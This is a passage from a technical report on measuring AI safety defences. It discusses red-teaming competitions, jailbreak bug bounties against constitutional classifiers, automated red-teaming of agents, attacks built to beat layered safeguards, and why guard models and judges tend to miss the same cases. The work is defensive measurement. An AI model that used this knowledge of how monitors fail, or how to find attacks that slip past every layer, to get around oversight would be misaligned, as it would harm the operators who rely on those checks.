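An attacker can also practise on a different model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attack attempts and hijacked all 13 models at least once. Attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse did not hold. Jain and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they replayed successful attacks. Those developed against GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 72% of trials, while those developed against Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in 5%. An attacker's ignorance of the target therefore protects a robust model fairly well, but hardly protects a weak one.

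Some attacks are also less likely to be detected than others. A user who tries many jailbreaks leaves a record of them in a single account. A prompt injection on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page, but each company running one of those agents sees only one attempt.

Testers can easily set the limit on an attacker's tries too low. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran attack campaigns of 500 rounds. The strongest defences that relied on a model's own judgement held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely. They would have scored very well in a test limited to 200 rounds. As attacker models improve and become cheaper, a limit that seems high enough now may be too low within a year.

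Those who assume a strong attacker seem to have the better argument, but it is reasonable to count limits that are built into the system. If the operator suspends an account after ten blocked attempts, for example, a test can assume ten tries per account. An attacker with 30 accounts still has 300 tries and, under the independence formula, a 95% chance against a pipeline that misses 1%. A safety claim should not depend on hopes about the attacker, such as that nobody will read the paper or rent enough computing power.

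Developers have to keep their chosen limits fixed when comparing results. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate estimates a probability that has no definite meaning until someone specifies the attacker's goals, the conditions and what counts as success. In their analogy, comparing a one-try rate with a best-of-many rate is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The 0.3% and 11.4% figures from the *Adaptive Adversaries* benchmark describe the same battles, but a careless reader could think they came from two systems of very different quality.

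Not every defence fails against a strong attacker. In the campaigns of 500 rounds, a filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted material, because in most of their scenarios an injection could not have changed which tools the agent called. These designs shrink the set $A$ directly, so they don't depend on recognising the attacker's wording. They suit only some tasks, because an agent that has to read an email before deciding what to do next cannot fix its whole plan in advance.

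## What red-teaming measures and what it leaves out

Red-teaming lets developers search for working attacks before an adaptive attacker does. Finding a working attack supports a very different conclusion from finding none.

A working attack proves that a failure exists. If a red-teamer gets an agent to leak one file, that is enough to show that the agent can leak files, without a confidence interval. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof". Red-teaming can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to look for, which a held-out split cannot do.

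Finding nothing is harder to interpret, because either the system is safe or the search was too weak. Let $p$ be the probability, before testing, that the system has a serious flaw, and $d$ the probability that the red team would find such a flaw if there were one. After a search that finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose the probability $p$ that the pipeline has a flaw is 50%. If a search with a 90% chance of detecting the flaw finds nothing, that probability falls to 9%, but it falls only to 44% if the search had a 20% chance. Nobody can measure this chance of detection, $d$, directly. It depends on the attackers' skill, access to the system, incentives and time, so a red-team report that omits these provides little evidence about safety.

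### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of red-teaming its Constitutional Classifiers, guard models that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model generates the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. About 183 actively took part. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a domain. The test used ten forbidden questions, and a successful report could earn up to $15,000. Participants submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten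 questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives.

Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs and participants' own reports that the total effort was 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant. They paid participants $95,000, about $20 an hour. A criminal group or a government might value a working attack far more, and the researchers acknowledge that participants might have found stronger attacks with better incentives. In other ways the test favoured the attackers, who knew the system's architecture and usually got feedback on which of their answers had counted.

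The bounty also exposed problems outside the classifiers. One apparent universal jailbreak worked only because a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after a classifier had flagged the reply. A held-out test of the classifiers would have missed this because they had worked correctly. Many of the best reports exploited the automatic grading, for instance with answers that collected points through sheer length.

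Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions that someone found a universal jailbreak during a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers. Earlier participants had failed to find one, but that did not mean none existed.

### Comparing four systems

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) red-teamed four systems with eight target questions. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

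The oldest design checks prompts and replies with separate classifiers. The second uses an "exchange classifier", which reads each reply together with its prompt. The third screens everything with a classifier that uses little compute and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. In the final system, a probe on the model's internal activations does the first screening, and the second stage also uses its score.

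| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The intervals overlap heavily. They are not in the paper, and they assume that red-teamers find vulnerabilities at random and at a constant rate (a Poisson model).

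It looks as if the exchange classifier halved the rate, but 13 finds against 2 is weak evidence. It received 24.5% of the two systems' combined queries. If both systems were equally vulnerable, each of the 15 finds would have had a 24.5% chance of being against the exchange classifier. The probability that it would have had two or fewer is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{15}{k}\,0.245^k\,0.755^{15-k} \approx 0.25$$

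A gap this large in the exchange classifier's favour would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.5 to 19. Even the final system's single vulnerability could be luck, since a result that good compared with the oldest design would occur by chance 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which would occur by chance between 4% and 5% of the time. The newer designs are probably better overall, but the counts can't show which of them is best.

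The tests also differed in ways that the intervals do not account for. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave red-teamers the old questions with their grading criteria. These changes probably helped the attackers, so they may hide some of the improvement. The query counts include only users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who were not really red-teaming. But a classifier that misses more attacks also refuses fewer queries, so the number of queries counted depends partly on the system under test.

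Discovery times don't settle the ranking of the systems either. The four universal jailbreaks of the oldest system took an average of 27 hours each to find, while the only one found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took an average of 33 hours, and the single one in the final system took 30. Most of these figures are the attackers' own estimates, and they cover only a few discoveries.

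Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Assuming a constant rate of discovery, the rule of three also applies to hours, so the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,736 hours. That is about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, or a week's work for 15 people.

### Experts outside the bounty

Assuming a constant rate means treating every hour of attack as equal, and the two-stage system shows why that is wrong. In 569,000 queries, no bounty participant found an attack that got the system to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unprotected model's. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools, so judging it by the bounty alone would have overestimated its strength.

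When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*, and outside red-teaming organisations had not found one either. But Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* reported that Anthropic acknowledged the UK AI Security Institute had already made early progress towards one.

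The institute's red team illustrates how much skill matters. It got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That system and its safeguards were different from Anthropic's, so the six hours cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's totals. Still, a developer who can run only one test may learn more from a few days with such a team than from thousands of hours with a crowd.

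### From chat to agents

The classifiers in these tests guard a chat model, and the standard for success was chosen for that setting. Someone trying to build a weapon needs many correct answers. If each of ten steps requires a detailed answer and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a model of this kind to argue that an imperfect defence can still prevent most of the harm from a process with many steps.

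This argument often fails for agents, because a single bad action can be enough to cause harm. If an attack succeeds once and sends a customer database to a stranger, the data has leaked even if the same attack would fail on the next seven tasks. Under the rule of "more than five of eight", that attack wouldn't count as a high-risk vulnerability. Also, a user writes the attack in the chat tests, whereas an agent may receive one from a web page or a tool. Sharma and colleagues say their results leave open how well the classifiers would work in other settings.

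The way to interpret the evidence still applies to agents, including the need for skilled outsiders. The lesson of the software error also applies, and it may matter even more for agents because a tool call that runs before a block takes effect may be impossible to undo, while a few extra words after a block are usually harmless.

### People and programs

A bounty covers few goals because human effort is scarce. Anthropic's red-teamers worked on eight or ten questions. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), an automated study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covered 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. It applied four families of attack to these requests and used three judge models to re-check every apparent success. An automated study is also much easier to extend to a newer model than one that relies on a crowd. Franco (2026) extended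 this one to Fable 5.1.

*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated red-teamer for agents that needs no access to the target's internals. A language model first lists harmful outcomes that the agent's tools make possible. It then writes several test cases for each outcome, varying the conditions or the sequence of tool calls that would lead to it. If the agent resists, an attacker model reads the record of the run and rewrites the test, up to three times.

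For each agent and type of risk, SIRAJ's tests covered an average of 28.4 different sequences of tool calls, compared with 5.8 for a fixed benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench. Automation improves coverage mainly by making it easier to write more tests. SIRAJ produced 1,920 tests, while the benchmark has 429. When Zhou and colleagues cut SIRAJ's set to 429 tests, it covered an average of only 6.6 sequences.

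The attacks can also take little compute to generate. Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on successful attacks by DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. Against agents running on GPT-5-mini, the small model succeeded in 49.7% of the tests that the agent had at first resisted. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 45.6%, or 50.3% when prompted to follow the same reasoning steps, and generated about three times as much text. But when all of an agent's tools were new to the small model, it did worse than DeepSeek-R1. An automated attacker can therefore perform worse on unfamiliar cases, as a guard model does. The simulated agents also lacked the large codebases and real websites that deployed agents work with.

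People and programs tend to find different attacks. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, note that people often miss strange-looking inputs that algorithms discover. Automated searches did not find some strategies that people invented, such as spreading a request over several turns. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, people as a group beat the automated search, so a program is not yet a full substitute for human red-teamers.

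The strongest argument for using programs as attackers is that developers can repeat the test. They can run the same attacker with the same budget against the old and new versions of a pipeline, so a difference beyond chance comes from the pipeline. Tests with human attackers are harder to repeat because people learn from one round to the next and organisers change the rules, as Anthropic did.

An automated test also needs a control that sends the plain harmful request as many times as the attack is tried, to show how much the attack itself adds. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old open model, 50 times each, at a setting that made its replies more random. At least one of the 50 replies counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best specialised jailbreak in an earlier comparison had a reported success rate of 88%. The two studies used different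 judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but repeated attempts may account for much of an attack's success.

### Why the success rate is not the rate of harm

Suppose red-teamers attack the invented pipeline on 200 tasks and reach their goal in 30, an attack success rate of 15%. This doesn't mean that 15% of the agent's runs will end in harm. The expected number of harmful events in a month is

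$$\text{harms} = A \times s \times h$$

where $A$ is the number of real attacks, $s$ is the share that get through, and $h$ is the share of those that do damage. Red-teaming estimates $s$ only for the red-teamers' own attacks. If their 15% happened to be right for real attackers and half of the successes did damage, 100 attacks a month would cause 7 or 8 harmful events, and 10,000 would cause 750.

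The rate also depends on how red-teamers adapt to the defence. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the queries from their bounty on a model with no safety training, and it gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, probably because attackers had distorted their questions to get past the classifiers. With both classifiers in place, the rate was 0.5%. This is a large reduction, but smaller than a reader would think if they assumed a starting rate of 100%.

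Some successful attacks are barely harmful. One of SIRAJ's test cases counts it as a leak if the agent emails the user's social security number to a friend at the user's request, though many people would call that following instructions. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden prompts about political activities from a published test set. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of them.

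Disagreement about how serious a bypass is can have large consequences. The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release, having learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but comparing Fable 5 with weaker models is a sensible way to judge how much an attacker gained.

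Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks. It scores how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, even if it works reliably. Agent developers would need to adapt the scale, because an attacker who gets an agent to hand over a private file may do serious harm without gaining any new capability.

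### Why a result expires

Even a thorough red-team result can go out of date when a better attacker appears, as the tests by Kurakin and colleagues showed. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models, as a measure of capability. More capable attackers succeeded more often. For a given target, success depended on the gap in capability between the two models:

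$$\ln\frac{\text{success rate}}{1-\text{success rate}} = a + b \times \text{gap}$$

The gap is the attacker's score minus the target's, after the same log transformation, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each target. The curve is S-shaped, so the success rate falls quickly once the target is clearly more capable than the attacker.

Stronger attacker models and new attack methods therefore both shift the gap in the attackers' favour. Anthropic published its result for the final classifiers in January 2026. In February, according to the US think tank CNAS (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed an attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. UK AISI describes it as an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

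The gap can also widen in the other direction, when the target improves and the red team doesn't. If the same people find fewer failures each year, the models may have become safer, or the people may no longer be good enough to test them. Panfilov and colleagues predict that human red-teamers will fall behind in this way. Their forecast is crude because it treats a person as a model with an exam score of about 90%. Capability also isn't the only thing that matters, since a few early Llama models resisted attacks much better than expected from their scores.

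The study covered models that refuse requests without a separate guard model. A guard does not improve when developers upgrade the agent's main model, so attackers may catch up with it faster. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends repeating red-teaming, especially when the system's structure changes. Repeating it also makes sense when a much stronger attacker model comes out.

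### Turning found attacks into a test

Red-teaming and held-out testing can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A red team can find attack families that the corpus lacks, and a new test set can then measure how often the pipeline misses them.

Developers want to train on the attacks they find. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms on ordinary coding work. That blocking rate applies to a technique the developers already know about. Once they add the attacks they found to the corpus, those attacks are in-distribution, and splitting them randomly into training and test sets has the same limits as any other random split.

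Re-running the attacks that red-teamers found is a poor measure of progress, since only attacks that worked were recorded. If the judge's decisions vary from run to run and it misses each of these attacks half the time, about half of them will fail on the next try even if the developers have fixed nothing. To see whether a fix helped, the developers have to re-run the attacks on the old version too.

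Anthropic's researchers separated training from testing more carefully. Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques they had not used to vary the training data. A later version of the classifiers raised the share of these attempts blocked from 14% to over 95%. Cunningham and colleagues tested on about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers whose work had never been used for training. They then chose the weights for combining classifiers that worked best on that same test set. This makes the combined scores slightly too good, though equal weights did nearly as well for their best combination.

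Suppose red-teamers find eight attacks that get past the pipeline, all from one family that is missing from the corpus. The developers ask one group to write 200 variants for training and another group to write 100 for a sealed test set. The pipeline misses 40 of the sealed variants before retraining and 4 afterwards. The 4% miss rate is a fair estimate for attacks in this family that resemble the second group's variants. It doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the retrained pipeline, so the red team has to attack again.

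The 40% is more useful for predicting how the pipeline will handle the next unknown family. It is a measured value of $m_{\text{new}}$, the miss rate on attacks from outside the corpus, which the developers previously had to guess. It is probably too high for a typical new family, because the red-teamers kept searching until they found a weak spot. The developers can reduce this bias by asking the red team to record every family it tries, and by writing fresh variants of the families that failed to get past the pipeline as well as those that succeeded.

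## From single layers to the whole system

The hypothetical pipeline's 1% miss rate comes from testing all three layers together. Developers often have only a separate score for each layer, and they calculate an estimate for the whole pipeline from those scores. But a layer's score doesn't show which cases it misses, and the pipeline's safety depends on whether the other layers miss the same cases.

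### The multiplication argument

If any layer can block a case on its own, an unsafe case gets through only when every layer misses it. The share of unsafe cases for which this happens is the joint miss rate. If the layers fail independently, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, the joint miss rate is the product of their own:

$$m_{\text{joint}} = m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_k$$

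Suppose that, tested alone on the 1,000 held-out unsafe cases, the invented pipeline's rules miss 500, its guard model misses 50 and its judge misses 80. Multiplying these miss rates gives 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.002, so the developers would expect the whole pipeline to miss two cases, but it missed ten.

The argument is tempting because it lets developers claim a very low miss rate after very little testing. They could test three layers on a few hundred cases each, find that each misses 1%, and claim that together the layers would miss one case in a million. Confirming that rate directly would take three million unsafe cases without a miss, by the rule of three.

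Multiplying the layers' miss rates also doesn't work for every arrangement of layers. In Anthropic's auto mode, the second step can overrule a block by the first, so adding the second step raised the miss rate, whereas multiplication would have predicted a fall.

### Why separately built layers fail together

Software engineers faced this question long before language models. They can make a system more reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. Knight and Leveson point out in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that this works only if programs developed independently also fail independently. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined 27 versions that programmers at two universities had written separately from one specification.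 Each version was extremely reliable alone, but several versions failed on the same input substantially more often than expected.

The teams don't have to share code or ideas for this to happen. It is enough that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two layers have nothing in common except that both struggle with the same tenth of the unsafe cases:

| Kind of case | Number | Missed by each layer | Expected misses by both |
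|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 5% (45 cases) | 2.25 |
| Hard | 100 | 55% (55 cases) | 30.25 |
| All | 1,000 | 10% (100 cases) | 32.5 |

Within each row, the layers fail independently, so multiplying their miss rates gives the correct joint miss rate. Multiplying their miss rates across all 1,000 cases gives 10 expected joint misses, less than a third of the actual number.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that see the same cases:

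$$m_{\text{joint}} = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two layers' misses, which is 0 if they are independent. In the table it is only 0.25, but that more than triples the joint miss rate compared with independence. $\rho$ is negative if each layer tends to catch the cases the other misses, and the joint miss rate is then lower than the product of the two layers' miss rates. Developers therefore need layers that miss different cases, and having different people build them doesn't guarantee that.

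### Rules and judges on the same actions

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested the multiplication argument on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a safety pipeline should block. Of the five layers, one is a set of 174 fixed text patterns and the other four are language-model judges (GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Each layer judged every action, regardless of what the others decided.

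Haiku and Opus each miss 10.5% of the 560 unsafe actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions, or about 6, would get past both. In fact 5.2%, or 29 actions, do. The rule layer misses more than either judge, at 13.4%, but only 1.3% of the actions, or 7, get past both it and Opus, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Replacing Haiku with the rule layer, which is weaker but of a different kind, therefore removes about three-quarters of the joint misses.

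To compare stacks whose layers have different miss rates, Yang asks how many independent layers would produce the observed result. If $n$ independent layers each miss a share $g$, their joint miss rate is $g^n$. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln m_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product). Haiku and Opus have the same miss rate, so $g$ is simply 0.105, and

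$$n = \frac{\ln 0.052}{\ln 0.105} = \frac{-2.96}{-2.25} \approx 1.3$$

By this measure, the two judges are worth about 1.3 independent layers.

The judges can also answer "review", which sends the action to a human. The results differ depending on whether that counts as a catch or a miss:

| Layers | Joint misses of 560, review counted as a catch | $n$ | Joint misses of 560, review counted as a miss | $n$ |
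|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 35 | 1.32 |
| Three Claude judges | 26 | 1.47 | 32 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and Haiku | 9 | 1.94 | 14 | 1.86 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.77 |

The rules combined with either of these judges miss far fewer actions than the three Claude judges combined. With five or fewer joint misses, $n$ is so uncertain that it is at best a rough bound.

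The measure can mislead when one layer is very weak. If one layer misses 10% and another misses 86%, including everything the first one misses, the weaker layer adds nothing and the joint miss rate stays at 10%. Yet $g$ is about 29% and $n$ is nearly 1.9. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible $n$ for each pair. For the rules with Opus, that minimum is 1.06, so a value of 2.06 does indicate that their misses hardly overlap.

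### More judges, from more companies

Yang found no clear benefit from using judges from different companies, which might be expected to make different mistakes. A DeepSeek judge shared misses with the other judges about as much as the Claude models did with one another.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same pattern on a task unrelated to safety. Nine models from seven families had to decide how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows from it or contradicts it, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would have predicted fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. With the same correction that Kaur used for attacks built from one template, the panel is worth

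$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

independent votes. If further judges were equally correlated, no panel of any size could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Several of the nine models are now old, and a panel that votes differs from a stack in which any layer can block. But a team that adds a fourth or fifth judge to its pipeline has little reason to expect much from it.

The reason the judges fail together is harder to establish. They may have picked up the same blind spots in training, or some actions may be difficult for any reader to judge. Yang estimated that shared difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the excess in joint misses, depending on the measure of difficulty. The cause matters less to developers than the size of the overlap, which they can measure directly.

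### What a layer adds to the others

If layers overlap this much, improving one of them may not improve the pipeline. Yang extended the rule layer with a pack of rules for cloud services. The layer's miss rate, counting review as a miss, fell by a fifth, from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the pack added nothing to any stack of three judges, because the judges already caught every action that the new rules caught.

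A poor score can be just as misleading, because a weak layer may catch actions that the others miss. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of the unsafe actions on its own, but it caught a few that three judges had let through. Yang also took all four possible sets of three judges and compared the effect of adding the full rule layer to each with that of adding a fourth judge. Summed over the four sets, and counting actions sent to review as missed, the rules caught 86 actions that the three judges had missed, and the fourth judge caught 22.

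Adding some fixed rules is not necessarily enough. On one of Yang's three collections, which covers cloud identity, secrets, networks and similar matters that the default rules were not written for, the rule layer missed 52.9% of the unsafe actions. It missed about 6% on each of the other two, but the developers had tuned the rules on one of those and patched them after failures on the other. Even if a layer with the higher miss rate fails independently of the other layer, it still lets through about half of the unsafe actions the other layer misses.

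A distribution shift can also make many cases hard for all the layers at once. Yang ran the rules and the Claude judges on risky shell code that another team had collected. Every layer missed most of the 558 cases, and the overlap between the rule layer's misses and each judge's was now about halfway between the level expected from independence and complete overlap. The near-perfect multiplication of miss rates on the main collections may therefore fail on new attacks, when developers would most need it.

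The results also depend on how to count "review" answers, which refer an action to a human. GPT-5.5 gave that answer for 47 of the 560 unsafe actions, far more often than any other layer. Its miss rate is 1.4% if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it counts as a miss, which makes it either by far the best judge or an ordinary one. By Yang's count, the choice reversed five conclusions, although in some of them only the size of an effect changed. The right way to count depends on what happens to the referred actions. Anthropic's paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so counting every referral as a catch would be generous.

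Yang's study has several limits. All three main collections come from the project that developed the rule layer, and the actions in them are test cases that people or models wrote, not records of real attacks. The data also don't prove that rules and judges fail independently. Yang set a standard for independence in advance, and no pair met it, largely because there were too few joint misses for precise estimates.

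Most importantly, no attacker adapted to the layers. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and then only has to fool the judge. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found that an attack designed for layered safeguards defeated them 71% of the time on a set of clearly harmful requests where they had resisted existing attacks. Nasr and colleagues also beat two defences used together. A low correlation between two layers on fixed cases is a good reason to pair them, but it is weak evidence of how they will perform against an attacker looking for cases that both miss.

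### Layers that interfere with one another

In Yang's study, every layer judged the same unaltered text. In many real pipelines, one layer rewrites the request, marks or deletes part of a tool's result, or restricts the available tools, and the next layer works with those changes. The pipeline can then behave in ways that no layer does alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven jailbreak defences around Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model. The strongest defence, a guard model, blocked nearly everything, so they also tested the other six without it. When they attacked each of the six separately, with its own attack, the best one let through attacks on 65% of the harmful requests, and 47% of the requests got past all six. If the defences worked as well together as they did separately, an attack on the combined six would also succeed on 47%. It succeeded on 57%, so combining the defences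 gave less than half the expected improvement over the best single one. They also tested four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member.

They also found that correlation can be a misleading measure of overlap. Two of the defences had a correlation of 1 on a shared set of 800 attack prompts because neither blocked any of them, so both passed on the undefended model's replies. This could be mistaken for strong evidence of a common weakness. Testing the model without any defence on the same prompts reveals the problem.

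Interference can also make a broken agent look safe. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, combined 13 defences against prompt injection in various ways and tested 66 configurations on the same tasks, including the agent with no defence. Each configuration faced 40 ordinary tasks and 240 runs with an attack. Three of them show the problem:

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
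|---|---|---|
| No defence | 13.3% | 80.0% |
| Two layers | 0.4% | 77.5% |
| Four layers | 0.0% | 5.0% |

Judged by attacks alone, the four-layer stack is the best of the three. But it completed only 2 of the 40 ordinary tasks, and an agent that does almost nothing is hard to hijack. Chen and colleagues traced the 38 failures and attributed 30 of them to interactions between layers, compared with six to a single layer. (The other two were unclear.)

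One of their examples from another pair of layers shows how this happens. The agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. The first layer added markers to the text to show that it came from outside. The second layer removes anything resembling an instruction. It normally skips very short strings, but the markers made the title long enough to check, so the layer deleted "Help" and the agent wrote "me" in the second file. Reversing the order of the two layers fixed the problem.

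The extra layers didn't add much protection either. When Chen and colleagues designed attacks for each complete stack, the attacks succeeded in 8% of 100 runs against both the two-layer and the four-layer stack. Both had seemed almost impossible to beat when tested with fixed attacks.

### Testing the assembled system

Developers can avoid most of these errors by testing the pipeline as they will release it, with the same layers in the same order and the same tools and models. They should also check which model replies, because a provider may change it without notice. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but an older version answered 50 of them. In 36 of those, the only sign of the change was a field in the record naming the model that had replied, so developers should save that field for every call in a test.

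The developers should also record every layer's verdict on every case. Normally a pipeline stops at the first block, and the later layers never see the case. For the test, the developers can let all the layers run and note what each would have decided. The invented pipeline's record might look like this:

| Layers counted | Joint misses of 1,000 if independent | Joint misses recorded |
|---|---|---|
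| All three | 2 | 10 |
| Guard model and judge | 4 | 20 |
| Rules and judge | 40 | 42 |
| Rules and guard model | 25 | 26 |

The guard model and the judge miss many of the same unsafe cases, while the rules' misses are nearly independent of theirs. Although the rules miss half of all unsafe cases, removing them would double the pipeline's misses from 10 to 20. A developer with one week would probably do better to look for another layer whose misses are as independent as the rules' than to improve the judge on cases the guard model already catches.

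The developers also need to test the running system with layers removed, because a table built from recorded verdicts is reliable only if no layer changes another's input. If the misses after removing a layer differ from those in the table, the layers are interacting. The developers should run each version on ordinary tasks as well as attacks, so that they don't mistake a broken agent for a safe one.

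Removing a layer can show that it provides nearly all the protection. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an output filter leaked nothing on its own, while a stack of defences that relied on a model's judgement still leaked without that filter. Stacking those defences did limit the damage, since the worst leak had a severity score of 0.10, compared with 0.9 or more for each defence alone.

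Removing one layer at a time can also make overlapping layers look less valuable than they are. The invented pipeline would miss 16 more cases without its judge and 32 more without its guard model. It would miss 490 more without both, because either layer alone catches most of those cases. Three layers have only seven possible combinations, so the developers can test all of them.

A removal test is harder to interpret when a layer receives only the doubtful cases, as the judge does in MCP-Guard, because the result depends on how the system handles those cases once the layer is off. In Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's gateway, the earlier layers send 7,453 of 25,000 prompts to a model that settles doubtful cases. Switching that model off changes 12 decisions if the gateway treats all doubtful prompts as malicious, 135 if it leaves them unresolved, and 674 if it passes them on as allowed. A reader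 who saw only one of these numbers could conclude that the model was useless or essential. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also surveyed 19 layered defences and found that 16 had been tested by removing or isolating parts to measure a layer's contribution, but only one had a clear account of what happened to a removed layer's cases.

They recommend a second test, in which the layer keeps running but its answer is fixed, once at "malicious" and once at "benign". The layer's answer can affect only the decisions that differ between the two runs. In their gateway, 152 decisions differed, and all of them concerned attacks. Even a perfect model in that position could therefore do no better than one that always answered "malicious". Replacing the model with a much stronger one changed 16 decisions out of 25,000. The same strong model changed 1,015 when they put it in an earlier layer, where its scores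 helped to decide which prompts counted as doubtful.

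## False alarms, thresholds and the reliability of labels

A pipeline that blocked every action would never miss an attack, so even a test of the complete system is little evidence of its quality unless the developers also report how much harmless work it stops. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate both depend on the labels, because a case counts as a miss only if someone has labelled it unsafe, and as a false alarm only if someone has labelled it safe.

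### One pipeline, several miss rates

A guard model usually outputs a score, and the pipeline blocks any case whose score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks and more harmless cases. Suppose the developers of the invented pipeline change only the guard model's threshold and repeat the held-out test:

| Guard model's threshold | Unsafe cases missed, of 1,000 | Safe cases blocked, of 1,000 |
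|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 60 |
| As released | 10 | 10 |
| High | 30 | 7 |

The same pipeline can have a miss rate of 0.4%, 1% or 3%, depending on its threshold. If a competitor advertises 0.5%, its detector may be better or its threshold may be lower. Miss rates are comparable only at equal false alarm rates, which is why Liu compared injection detectors at thresholds that flag 1% of benign cases.

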